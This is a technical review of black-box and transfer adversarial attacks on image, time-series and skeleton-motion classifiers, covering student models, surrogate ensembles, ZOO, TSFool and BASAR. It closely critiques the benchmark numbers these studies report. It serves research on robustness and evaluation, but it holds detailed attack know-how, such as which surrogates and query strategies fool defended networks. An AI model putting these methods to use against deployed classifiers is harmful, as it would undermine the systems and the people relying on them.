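The student only has to match the target near x. In the linear case, if the target returns its score, the score of a failed example x + eu gives the target's slope along u, which can be used to correct the student's slope in that direction. Measuring k random directions out of n gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about √(k/n), so a cosine of 0.3 on a 3,072-value image would take about 276 queries. A student may need fewer because its architecture and the real images in its training set already bias it towards plausible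 directions. If the target returns only a label, a failure shows only that e cos θ was too small.

The theorem states that some finite round N produces an example that transfers, on these conditions:

- Every student gives the target's label on all of its training points, with each probability within ε/4 of the target's. (Here ε is a tolerance, not the perturbation budget.)
- The difference between student and target never changes faster than some fixed rate β near x, however many students the attacker trains.
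- PGD fools every student within the budget.
- The tolerance ε is less than half the gap between the student's two highest probabilities on the final example.

The proof relies on the fact that an infinite sequence of examples within a bounded distance of x must contain some that lie arbitrarily close together, so eventually a new example falls within ε/(4β) of an earlier one that failed to transfer. The current student has trained on that earlier example, so it is within ε/4 of the target there. The difference between the models can grow by at most another ε/4 over such a short distance. If the student's preferred label leads by more than 2ε, the target must choose the same label, and the new example transfers.

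The proof doesn't show how large N is, and in the worst case it is enormous. A ball in 3,072 dimensions can hold at least 2<sup>3072</sup> points that are all at least half its radius apart, so the examples could stay that far apart for more queries than any attacker could make. PGD probably returns to similar points much sooner, but the theorem doesn't establish that. A guarantee of success after finitely many queries is also weak for digital images, because only finitely many 8-bit images lie within the budget, and trying them all would also find any adversarial example that exists.

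The theorem also doesn't prove that every target can be fooled. If the target gives the correct label everywhere within the budget, no example can transfer, so at least one of the conditions must fail. Most likely, PGD eventually stops fooling the students because they learn to copy the target's correct labels. The conditions on β and ε are also hard to guarantee in advance. Students trained to fit more and more closely spaced points may become steeper, and the gap between their two highest probabilities may shrink. The researchers choose ε based on the final student's gap, but that student's training already depended on ε.

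In experiments, the Model Mimic Attack needed fewer queries than the Square attack, a query attack based on random search, when the student was a small convolutional network, but more when it was a ResNet-18. The target was a ResNet-50 with 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05. With the small student, the Model Mimic Attack took an average of 32.8 queries on CIFAR-10 and 24 on CIFAR-100 to find its first successful example. With the ResNet-18 student, it took 530 and 407. Square took 368 on CIFAR-10 and 193 on CIFAR-100.

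These averages cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how many images the method failed on. They also seem to omit some queries. The CIFAR-10 attack with a ResNet-18 student began with 600 images, each of which needed a query, yet its reported average is 530 queries. The omission would matter less for the small student, which began with ten images. With five starting images and only five adversarial examples per round, the attack reached its limit on rounds without succeeding.

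The experiments give little support to the idea behind the theorem, that repeated correction makes the student's examples transfer. The researchers varied how they split a fixed total of 200 queries between training and attacking. After one round of training, when the student had trained on about ten queries, 66% of attempts already succeeded on CIFAR-10 and 84% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 68% after 17 rounds, though the last two rounds reached 74% and 72%. On CIFAR-100, it rose to 90% over 19 rounds, with nearly all of the gain in the last two.

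A student with so little training is unlikely to have copied the target well, so the target may have been easy to fool near these images. Running PGD on a student trained on true labels, or adding random noise of the same size, would have tested this. The attacker also has to train new students and make new queries for every image, whereas a student can usually attack many images once trained.

The guarantee applies only when the target returns probabilities. Lukyanov and colleagues say that extending it to targets that return only labels would require significant changes, and suggest instead estimating the chance of transfer within a given number of rounds.

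## Large comparisons of targets, inputs and classes

In theory, a surrogate attack can work on one target, image or class and fail on the next. Large benchmarks can show how often this happens because they run many attacks against many targets. Most of them use ready-made surrogates rather than students, and a student could do better or worse than the published rates. A ready-made surrogate has usually learned the target's task from a full training set with true labels, while a student may have only a few thousand queries to learn from. But the student has seen the target's own answers, which could help a lot if the target is unusual.

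In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the surrogate most like a student came from Yang and colleagues. It was trained on a teacher's probabilities, but the teacher was never the target. Averaged over the twelve targets other than ResNet-50, attacks from this surrogate succeeded 56.3% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the same attack from an ordinary ResNet-50. Some of the gain may come from architecture, because the benchmark used a network that Yang's team had trained.

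### One average over thirteen targets

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks on 1,000 photographs. The thirteen targets were four convolutional networks, four vision transformers (some hybrids with convolutional layers) and five defences. One defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then denoises it with a diffusion model, which should remove the perturbation before classification.

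The simplest way to use several surrogates is Liu and colleagues' ensemble attack, which averages the surrogates' predicted probabilities and attacks the average. Wang and colleagues ran it on all four convolutional networks. The table compares this with running the same iterative attack, FGSM with momentum, on ResNet-50 alone. All figures are untargeted success rates in percent at a budget of 16/255.

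| Target | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 100.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 99.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 99.5 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 32.2 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 52.6 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 67.5 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 65.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.6 | 43.4 |
| HGD, a denoiser | 17.9 | 63.0 |
| Randomized smoothing | 27.4 | 31.4 |
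| NRP, a purifier | 58.5 | 93.8 |
| DiffPure | 13.3 | 20.6 |
| Average of all thirteen | 38.3 | 66.8 |
| Average of the last nine | 27.7 | 52.2 |

The benchmark reports an average success rate of 66.8% for the ensemble attack. Four of the thirteen rates in that average are close to 100% because the attacker had those networks' gradients, so they measure direct attacks. Without them the average is 52.2%, but few of the nine remaining targets have rates near it. Against DiffPure, for example, the attack succeeds about one time in five.

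The results for two of the defences are harder to interpret. The adversarially trained network already scores about 40% under plain FGSM, so the attack may have caused very few of the errors in its 43.4%. NRP's jump from 58.5% to 93.8% is suspiciously large for a defence, perhaps because the classifier behind the purifier resembles one of the four surrogates. The benchmark does not identify that classifier.

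Using four surrogates instead of one still raised the success rate on all nine of the other targets, and more than doubled it on each transformer. Newer attacks have narrowed the gap further without extra surrogates. OPS, from 2025, applies random transformations to the surrogate and random perturbations to the image as it searches. Using only a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled ViT on 90.6% of images and DiffPure on 88.9%, and averaged 87.7% across the nine targets. It probably needed much more computation, though. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of steps at ten but not the number of gradients per step, and warn that many recent attacks succeed by computing more gradients.

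Newer attacks do not always perform better, though. An earlier attack, VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step using gradients from nearby points, averages 52.7% over all thirteen targets. Two later attacks of the same general type, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which researchers tested a new attack against weak or unrelated baselines.

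### Permissive and strict protocols

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) questions whether the usual test measures transfer at all. The test's budget of 16/255 may let an attacker damage an image so much that many classifiers would fail on it even if they shared no weakness. The researchers call this test permissive and add stricter ones that use a smaller budget, require a chosen wrong label, or both. They use 500 images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack, so errors the models already made can't count as successes.

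The table gives average success rates in percent on three undefended targets (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B), with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. BFA perturbs the surrogate's internal features, AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack, and MEF searches for flat regions of the loss.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
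| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |

The researchers' main test is the untargeted one at 4/255. At that budget, all five attacks still fooled the ResNet-50 itself on at least 96.4% of images, so nearly all of the drop comes from weaker transfer to other models. OPS's gains on transformers in Wang's benchmark therefore hold for large perturbations but mostly disappear for small ones.

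The targeted results are less clear because some attacks rarely succeeded even on the surrogate. At 16/255, AWT produced the chosen label there only 13.6% of the time and BFA 27.0%, which left few successful examples to transfer. The attacks ran for ten steps, while Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300.

Changing the surrogate can matter more than changing the attack. PGD's average success rate was 6.2% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With an adversarially trained Swin-B and the same budget, it averaged 78.5% on undefended targets, higher than OPS with ResNet-50. Shared architecture can't be the main reason, because although one of those targets was an undefended Swin-B, PGD also fooled ConvNeXt-B on 68.0% of images and ViT-B on 71.4%. OPS also improved, from 71.9% to 95.5%, when it used ConvNeXt-B instead of ResNet-50.

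The researchers conclude that permissive tests can overestimate true transfer. This is a fair warning about comparing attacks, but their evidence that the perturbations damage the image is weaker. Both PGD runs had the same per-pixel limit, and one of them barely affected the targets, so the size of the limit alone doesn't explain the 78.5%. Perturbations made on a robust network may be especially effective at disrupting shapes that all classifiers use. Whether to call that damage or a shared weakness is partly a matter of definition, and the distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who is allowed changes of 16/255.

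The two benchmarks also report different success rates for the same attacks. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the feature-based attack P2FA fooled a Swin transformer 83.2% of the time in Wang's benchmark and 33.4% in the July 2026 study. The rates for OPS were 96.3% and 67.2%. Clean errors, which are images the target misclassifies without any attack, explain only part of the difference. Iterative FGSM scored 15.7% on Wang's Swin with clean errors included, so they are unlikely to account for more than about 16 points of P2FA's 50-point gap. The rest could come from the choice of images or from different trained versions of the networks. Wang and colleagues say that newer standard ResNet weights are more robust, and they recommend that everyone use them.

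### Do robust networks make better surrogates?

Two studies from late 2025 seem to disagree about whether an attacker should use a surrogate that is itself robust to attack. In November, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reported no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transfer. In December, *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reported that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates than ordinary ones.

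The November study covers nine attacks and 181 networks. To test whether a surrogate's robustness is related to its success, the researchers ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by how well they withstood a strong direct attack. They split the ranking into ten groups, picked one network at random from each, and used each pick as a surrogate to attack the other defended networks. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success lay between −0.5 and 0.5.

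Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a correlation. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.86. The result is good evidence that the most robust surrogate isn't reliably the best, but a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed.

Awad and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. They used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions, and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages gradients along a path that brightens a black image until it becomes the input x:

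$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx x_i\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{s}x\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here f is the surrogate's output, i is a pixel and s is the number of brightness levels, set to 20. The attacker adds up these averages from step to step and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total.

They report the targets' accuracy after the attack. This makes robust targets look weaker than they are, because those targets were less accurate to begin with (64.3% on average, against 78.3% for ordinary targets). The table instead shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost. The first two columns of figures come from the November study, which tried three defended surrogates on each dataset, and the last comes from Awad and colleagues.

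| Surrogate and target | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary against ordinary | 71.4 | 33.2 | 45.4 |
| Defended against ordinary | 14.7 to 22.2 | 5.4 to 8.2 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary against defended | 2.5 | 1.7 | 16.2 |
| Defended against defended | 7.2 to 9.0 | 3.4 to 4.4 | 51.2 |

The headline claims rest on different comparisons. The November correlations are among defended surrogates only, while Awad and colleagues compare ordinary surrogates with defended ones, all trained against the same small budget. In both studies, defended surrogates work better against defended targets. In the November study, the best average loss on defended CIFAR-10 networks was 4.6 points with ordinary surrogates and 17.2 with a defended one. Earlier benchmarks that used only ordinary surrogates therefore underestimated how vulnerable defended networks are to surrogate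 attacks.

The November and December studies do conflict over ordinary targets. Defended surrogates were far worse in the November study but slightly better in the December one, where the adversarially trained version did better in 27 of the 32 pairings. In most of the exceptions, the surrogate and target were closely related models. For example, an ordinary DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.45%, while its robust version cut it to only 11.95%.

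The perturbation budget is the most likely explanation. A robust surrogate is hard to fool, so at a small budget the attack may fail on the surrogate itself. The November study used budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, which the source of its defended networks also uses to measure robustness. Awad and colleagues trained their networks against changes of only 2/255 and then attacked with 16/255. Even at 5/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of the robust versions of their four surrogates to less than 9%. Budget had the same effect in the July 2026 study, where PGD run directly on four robust networks succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images at 4/255 and on 63.0% to 95.2% at 16/255.

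The results for LGV, one of the nine attacks in the November study, also support this. LGV keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, which may erase the defence. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 89.5 points, while none of the other eight attacks lowered it by more than 26.8.

Other differences between the two studies could also contribute to their differing results. Awad's team used one attack, while the November comparison compared single defended surrogates with either a group of ordinary ones or the surrogates that each attack's inventors chose. It would be better to train one architecture at several strengths of adversarial training, attack it at several budgets and keep the targets fixed. This might show that mild adversarial training helps where strong training does not, which would fit both studies.

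Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on meaningful parts of an object, and that attacks on those parts therefore transfer widely. In one example, the pixels that mattered most to a robust DenseNet121 lay on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feathers and background. The explanation is plausible, but a few example images aren't enough to establish that this is why the attacks transfer.

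The July 2026 study measured similarity between networks more systematically, by marking every pixel value in each image as positively sensitive, negatively sensitive or insensitive, depending on the gradient, and comparing these maps across networks. Robust classifiers had similar maps even when their architectures differed, while the maps of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common. Sharing an architecture was not enough to make attacks transfer well. At 4/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images, and the reverse attack succeeded on 5.6%.

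### Which images an attack fools

Success rates also depend on the starting images. Keeping only the images that every model classifies correctly removes clean errors, but it probably also removes many images close to a decision boundary, where a perturbation in a poorly chosen direction can still succeed.

Suppose a target correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 images, and 500 of those are also classified correctly by every other model in the comparison. If an attack fools the target on 10% of these 500 and on 60% of the other 400, its success rate is 32% on the 900 images but only 10% on the shared 500. Using the shared set makes comparisons between targets fairer, because they are all tested on the same images, but it is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed on an ordinary mix of inputs.

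Some images are much harder to attack than others, even within the shared set. When the July 2026 researchers ran PGD directly on a robust ResNet-50, they fooled it on 32.2% of images at a budget of 4/255 and on 88.2% at 16/255. A surrogate attack that fails on the remaining 11.8% may not be missing any adversarial examples that a direct attack of the same kind would find.

To allow for this, the researchers divide the surrogate attack's success rate by the direct attack's. At 4/255, examples made on a robust Swin-B fooled a robust ViT-B on 13.6% of images, and a direct attack fooled it on 42.0%, which gives a ratio of about a third. The surrogate attack's successes could all be among the images on which the direct attack succeeded, or they could include some that the direct attack missed. Only per-image results would settle this, and they would also show whether several surrogates fool the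 target on the same easy images or together cover more images.

The number of images limits how precisely a study can measure a low success rate. An attack with no successes on 500 images could still have a true success rate as high as 0.6%. Wang and colleagues and the July 2026 researchers also both used images from the popular ImageNet-compatible dataset, so where their results agree, they may have tested the same photographs.

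### Similar classes and chosen labels

These benchmarks use too few images to find coverage gaps among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The July 2026 study used 500 images, so it left at least half of the classes untested. Awad and colleagues used two images per class, so an attack that succeeds on 75% of images regardless of class would fail on both images in about 62 classes by chance. The November 2025 study used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or 1,000 per class, which would be enough to find gaps, but it reports only averages over all ten classes.

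An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong label, so mistaking one terrier for another counts as much as mistaking a dog for a truck. The attack can succeed by crossing the nearest class boundary, which in ImageNet often separates two very similar classes, since the dataset includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. None of the four benchmarks reports which wrong labels the targets gave, so they can't show how many successes are confusions between similar classes. Researchers could check by grouping similar classes and also counting only the errors that fall outside the true class's group.

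Targeted attacks give indirect evidence because they have to reach a label chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted versions of several attacks, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the target labels supplied with the dataset. The table shows average success rates on the other seven undefended networks. STM mixes the image with restyled copies, DeCoWA warps it, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of it, and L2T learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step.

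| Attack | Untargeted, % | Targeted, % |
|---|---|---|
| STM | 79.3 | 15.1 |
| DeCoWA | 81.8 | 25.9 |
| BSR | 84.5 | 27.0 |
| L2T | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| OPS | 96.5 | 23.7 |

For four of the five, targeted success is less than a third of untargeted success, even though the targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for ten. Many of the untargeted successes were probably errors that the attacker could not have directed to a chosen class. The choice of class also matters, as it did in the time-series tests, so an attacker who always picked a similar class would probably do better than these averages.

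L2T's targeted success rate comes within eight points of its untargeted rate, so a large gap between the two is no longer inevitable on undefended networks. The improvement since 2017 is clearest for ensembles. Liu and colleagues' targeted attack averaged 26.2%, but almost all of its successes were on the four convolutional networks. It never succeeded on ViT and reached at most 0.9% on any other transformer or defence. MBA, a 2023 method that samples many versions of a surrogate's weights, reached 14.8% on ViT and 68.5% on Visformer. SASD-WS reached 18.3% and 64.5%. It flattens the surrogate's loss through self-distillation, in which a network serves as its own teacher, so here too distillation helps an attack without copying the target.

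Targeted attacks still rarely succeed against some defences. L2T produced the chosen label on 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained network, 0.0% against randomized smoothing and 2.9% against DiffPure. It reached 86.8% against the HGD denoiser, so a defence doesn't always help. The low figures are easier to trust than untargeted ones, because a classifier's error on an unmodified image rarely matches the chosen label.

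OPS is the exception, with targeted success rates in the benchmark of 45.2% on the adversarially trained network and 36.3% on randomized smoothing, where no other targeted attack exceeds 0.4%. Oddly, these rates are also higher than its rates on all seven undefended networks in the table above. The method may really be this strong, but an evaluation error seems at least as likely, and someone should repeat the test before treating this gap as closed.

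## Student attacks as baselines for other attacks

Researchers who propose a new attack usually compare it with older ones, often including a student or transfer attack. The surrogate attack tends to have the lowest success rate, sometimes by more than 80 percentage points. Such a gap may mean that students make poor surrogates. It may also mean that the researchers gave the baseline fewer queries, a harder goal or different inputs, or that they used a ready-made surrogate instead of training a student.

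### ZOO and a student grown from 150 images

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, proposed an attack that needs no surrogate because it estimates the target's own gradient from queries. The attacker raises one pixel by a tiny amount h, queries the target, lowers the pixel by h, queries again, and computes the slope:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+h e_i)-f(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here e<sub>i</sub> selects pixel i and h is 0.0001. The loss f comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it uses the logarithms of the target's probabilities because a black-box target does not reveal logits. For an untargeted attack on an image with true label y, it is

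$$f(x) = \max\Big\{\log p_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y}\log p_j(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

The attacker minimises the squared length of the change plus a constant c times f. Estimating the full gradient for a small colour image would take 6,144 queries, so ZOO estimates the slopes with respect to 128 randomly chosen pixel values at a time and adjusts only those.

Chen's team compared ZOO with the direct Carlini-Wagner attack and with a student attack built from public code for Jacobian-based augmentation. The student had the target's exact architecture, and its training set grew from 150 test images over five rounds. They attacked the student with FGSM at ε = 0.4 and with a Carlini-Wagner attack set to push images well past the student's decision boundary, which should help them transfer to the target. They planned 200 untargeted attempts per dataset and 900 targeted ones, with each of 100 images aimed at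 all nine wrong classes. The table shows success rates in percent, with the average Euclidean size of the change to the image in brackets where the paper gives it.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Carlini-Wagner | 100 (1.48) | 100 (2.01) | 100 (0.18) | 100 (0.38) |
| ZOO | 100 (1.50) | 98.9 (1.99) | 100 (0.20) | 96.8 (0.40) |
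| Student, FGSM | 40.6 | 7.5 | 76.1 | 11.5 |
| Student, Carlini-Wagner | 33.3 (3.61) | 26.7 (5.27) | 25.3 (2.97) | 5.3 (5.74) |

ZOO nearly matches the direct attack's success rate, with perturbations of almost the same size. Carlini-Wagner perturbations computed on the student are about 2.5 times as large as the direct attack's on MNIST and more than 15 times as large on CIFAR-10, yet most of them fail. A tight limit on perturbation size therefore can't explain those failures.

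The 76.1% success rate for FGSM on CIFAR-10 overstates the attack's strength. At ε = 0.4, every colour value may move by 40% of its range, and the whole change can have a length of up to 22, about 110 times ZOO's average. Random noise of that size might also fool the target often, but the paper includes no such control. The targeted rates support this suspicion. An attack that always sent an image to the same wrong class, regardless of the attacker's choice, would succeed on one attempt in nine, or 11.1%, so FGSM's targeted rates of 11.5% and 7.5% are no evidence that the attacker controlled the label. Only the student's Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST clearly exceeds 11.1%.

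Student attacks can take far fewer queries than ZOO. Doubling a set of 150 images five times takes at most 4,800 queries, after which the attacker can use the student on any number of images. One pass of ZOO over a single digit can take 768,000 queries (3,000 steps, 128 pixels per step, two queries per pixel), and the attack makes up to nine passes to find the best c. ZOO also needs probabilities, while Jacobian-based augmentation needs only labels. Having only labels was a large handicap for Zhou and colleagues' students.

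The student in Chen and colleagues' test was probably also a weak example of its kind. It had the same architecture as its target but reached only 40.6%. The nine digit students in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which had one more round of augmentation, reached at least 43.48% at the same ε, and the best of them also shared the target's architecture. The four untargeted rates for Chen and colleagues' student are not multiples of 0.5%, so the researchers must have computed them on a different number of images from the 200 they state.

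The student has an advantage in computing time, which success rates don't measure. Training it on MNIST took 6.16 minutes, and each FGSM example then took two milliseconds. ZOO took 1.38 minutes per digit, so the student took less total time for five or more digits. An attacker who needs any 100 working examples, rather than a working version of one particular image, might reasonably prefer the student.

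Chen's team did not run a surrogate attack on ImageNet. They argued that a student of Inception-v3 would need too large a network and too many queries, and the table lists the surrogate attack's result as not available rather than as a failure. ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images, and the direct attack fooled it on all of them.

ZOO has its own coverage gap in the ImageNet images it missed, partly because it limited its search to save queries. It looked only for coarse changes on a 32 × 32 grid, which it then enlarged to the size of the image. When the researchers let the grid grow in stages to 128 × 128 for one missed image, a bagel, the network labeled it "grand piano" after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries. This shows that a query attack can miss an input on which the target is vulnerable, though one image doesn't show how many of the other missed images could be attacked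 successfully with a finer grid.

### Estimated gradients against a ready-made surrogate

*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) describes a more efficient attack. It estimates slopes in the same way but uses them in FGSM and its iterative form. To save queries, it estimates one slope for each group of eight random pixels, or for each of the main patterns in which the images vary. These are its untargeted results at budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

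| Attack | Queries per MNIST image | Success, % | Queries per CIFAR-10 image | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, every pixel | 1,568 | 92.9 | 6,144 | 86.0 |
| One step, groups of eight | 196 | 61.5 | 768 | 66.8 |
| Iterative, every pixel | 62,720 | 100.0 | 61,440 | 100.0 |
| Iterative, groups of eight | 8,000 | 98.4 | 7,680 | 99.0 |

By one estimate, ZOO uses about 1.5 million queries per MNIST image, 192 times as many as the iterative attack with groups of eight, and about 510,000 per CIFAR-10 image, 67 times as many.

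The transfer baseline used a second network of a different architecture, trained on the same dataset, rather than a student. The researchers attacked this network with single-step FGSM and submitted the results to the target without querying it beforehand. The single-step attack with estimated gradients clearly beat this baseline on both datasets and performed almost as well as direct FGSM. Since every attack took one step at the same ε, the comparison isolates the effect of the gradient's source better than ZOO's does. The researchers also tried adding random noise and shifting images along the difference between two classes' average images. These controls measure how many errors a change of a given size causes without a surrogate or queries.

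The comparison is still between a surrogate attack that makes no queries to the target and a single-step attack that makes 1,568 per image. Over the 10,000 MNIST test images, the single-step attack made about 15.7 million queries. An attacker allowed that many could have the target label the whole MNIST training set more than 250 times, and would have no reason to rely on a surrogate trained without the target's outputs.

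Restricting access to the target's outputs could even reverse the ranking of student and estimation attacks. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the target's probabilities to two decimal places, none of their estimation attacks succeeded on more than 28.0% of images at the same settings. A small change to a few pixels often moves a probability by less than the rounding step, so the estimated slope is zero. Rounding rarely changes the top label, so it would barely affect a student trained on labels.

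### What TSFool's 19.54% measures

A transfer attack does especially badly in the main table of *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022), which is by a different team from the image benchmark. The targets are LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a series one step at a time, trained on ten UCR datasets. Auto-Attack is an ensemble of strong attacks, most of which use gradients. The Boundary Attack uses only labels. It starts with an input the target already gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original. The last column comes from a second test on inputs that TSFool had selected.

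| Attack | Success, % | Size of change, % of data range | Success on selected series, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 19.54 | 7.68 | 28.40 |
| FGSM | 72.12 | 37.13 | 83.94 |
| Auto-Attack | 80.11 | 22.55 | 84.29 |
| Boundary Attack | 79.01 | 3.04 | 39.32 |
| TSFool | 87.76 | 4.63 | 87.76 |

For the transfer attack, the researchers gave the LSTMs altered series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had made with the basic iterative method on a ResNet and published. They trained no surrogate themselves, so the 19.54% measures how well one ready-made surrogate transfers to a quite different kind of network and is not evidence about students. The transfer attack also had a smaller perturbation limit, since the published series stay within 0.1 of the originals at every point, while FGSM and Auto-Attack ran at their software's default of 0.3.

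The 19.54% average leaves out the datasets with the highest and lowest results, and the plain average is 21.48%. The table also lists 250 generated samples for the transfer attack and 300.75 for most of the others, without explaining the difference. The detailed results give a separate sample count for the transfer attack on only four datasets (400, 600, 400 and 600), and their sum divided by eight is exactly 250. The researchers therefore probably left out the other six datasets by mistake. If the transfer attack used as many series as the other attacks on those six, the average should be about 443.

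More seriously, those four counts don't match the counts for the other attacks, which used between 139 and 291 series on the same datasets. The transfer attack therefore can't have been tested on the same inputs. The published series may come from a different split of the data.

The LSTMs' errors without any attack make all the success rates harder to interpret. On each of the six two-class datasets, at least one attack has a success rate exactly equal to the LSTM's ordinary accuracy, such as 74.00% on the heart recordings in ECG200 and 96.50% on ItalyPowerDemand. This would happen if the attack reversed every prediction and the researchers then counted labels that differ from the truth, because reversing a wrong prediction in a two-class problem makes it right. The 74.00% on ECG200 would then mean that the attack changed the prediction for every recording.

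The same way of counting inflates the transfer attack's success rate. On ECG200 the rate is 27.00%, but the LSTM already mislabelled 26.00% of the unaltered series. The transfer attack seems to have used the same series as the other attacks on six datasets. On five of them, its rate is 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points above the LSTM's error on unaltered series. On the sixth, a set of finger-bone outlines, it is 5.5 points below. The published perturbations therefore hardly affected these LSTMs, and the direct attacks probably outperform the transfer attack by more than the averages suggest.

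TSFool's own success rate has a different denominator, as it is calculated over only the examples the attack generates. The attack finds series that the LSTM misclassifies even though they resemble others of their true class. It pairs each with the most similar series that the LSTM classifies correctly, and shifts the correct series towards the misclassified one until the LSTM's label for it is about to change. It then repeatedly adds small random noise to make a batch of examples. All of its sample counts are multiples of 20, which suggests batches of 20. The 80 examples on GunPoint would then come from only four pairs, so a success rate of 100% there doesn't measure how well the attack works on the rest of the 150 test series.

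TSFool finds its starting series using a simplified model of the LSTM, built from the network's outputs or internal states. This model is also a copy of the target, but TSFool uses it to choose inputs rather than to compute gradients.

Wang, Du and colleagues recognised that TSFool might benefit from choosing its inputs, so they reran the other attacks on the series it selected. They conclude that the overall ranking holds, but TSFool's lead over Auto-Attack fell from 7.65 points to 3.47, and the Boundary Attack's success rate halved. The transfer attack's success rate rose to 28.40%. Existing errors shouldn't inflate that figure, because TSFool selects series that the LSTM labels correctly. However, each selected series also has a misclassified neighbour, which may make it easier to attack than average.

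### BASAR and success by construction

*BASAR* (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) attacks classifiers that recognise human actions from skeleton movements. One of its baselines is Harford and colleagues' student attack on multivariate time series. Both attacks use only labels, so they have equal access in this comparison.

The two datasets are HDM05, with 130 kinds of action, and NTU, with 60. The three targets are ST-GCN and MS-G3D, which learn from joints and bones, and SGN, which also receives the type of each joint. The researchers also tested SMART, a gradient attack on skeletal motion, with a recurrent network and a graph network as ready-made surrogates. The table shows success rates in percent.

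| Dataset and target | Student, targeted | Recurrent surrogate, targeted | Recurrent surrogate, untargeted | Graph surrogate, targeted | Graph surrogate, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05, ST-GCN | 3.27 | 3.20 | 66.87 | 2.33 | 86.10 |
| HDM05, MS-G3D | 2.18 | 30.31 | 86.88 | 2.46 | 88.73 |
| HDM05, SGN | 2.91 | 29.69 | 89.25 | 3.28 | 0.41 |
| NTU, ST-GCN | 12.00 | 2.27 | 89.25 | 0.19 | 12.88 |
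| NTU, MS-G3D | 12.90 | 1.16 | 99.33 | 0.00 | 3.08 |
| NTU, SGN | 0.00 | 1.42 | 98.25 | 1.83 | 97.75 |

BASAR's rate is 100% in every case, both targeted and untargeted. Diao and colleagues left the student attack out of the untargeted test because, they said, it was not designed for one. But Harford and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success even though their generator aimed at one class, and the same rule would have worked here. The omission matters because the student's untargeted rate could have been high. On NTU, the recurrent surrogate fooled MS-G3D on 99.33% of motions when any error counted and on 1.16% when the label had to be the chosen one. The student did about eleven times better than that surrogate on the targeted version of the same test.

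The student's rates on HDM05 also don't fit the stated sample of 490 motions. Ten successes out of 490 would be 2.04% and eleven would be 2.24%, so 2.18% is impossible. All three rates fit a sample of 275.

BASAR's 100% follows from how the attack works. For a targeted attack on a motion x, it starts with x′, a real motion from the chosen class. For an untargeted one, it starts with a motion from any other class. It then repeats three steps:

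1. Take a small random step sideways, at right angles to the line from x′ to x, to get around obstacles in the boundary.
2. Move towards the original, to x′ + β(x − x′), and reduce β if the target no longer gives a wanted label.
3. Adjust the pose so that bones keep their length and joints bend only as far as a human's can, and move back towards x′ if this has cost the wanted label.

The attack starts from a motion that the target already gives a wanted label, and it keeps a new version only if the label is still a wanted one, so it cannot fail. Replacing the original with the starting motion and making no further changes would also score 100%. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the work with more targets, more datasets and a defence, but its attack starts from the same kind of motion,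 so its success is also guaranteed.

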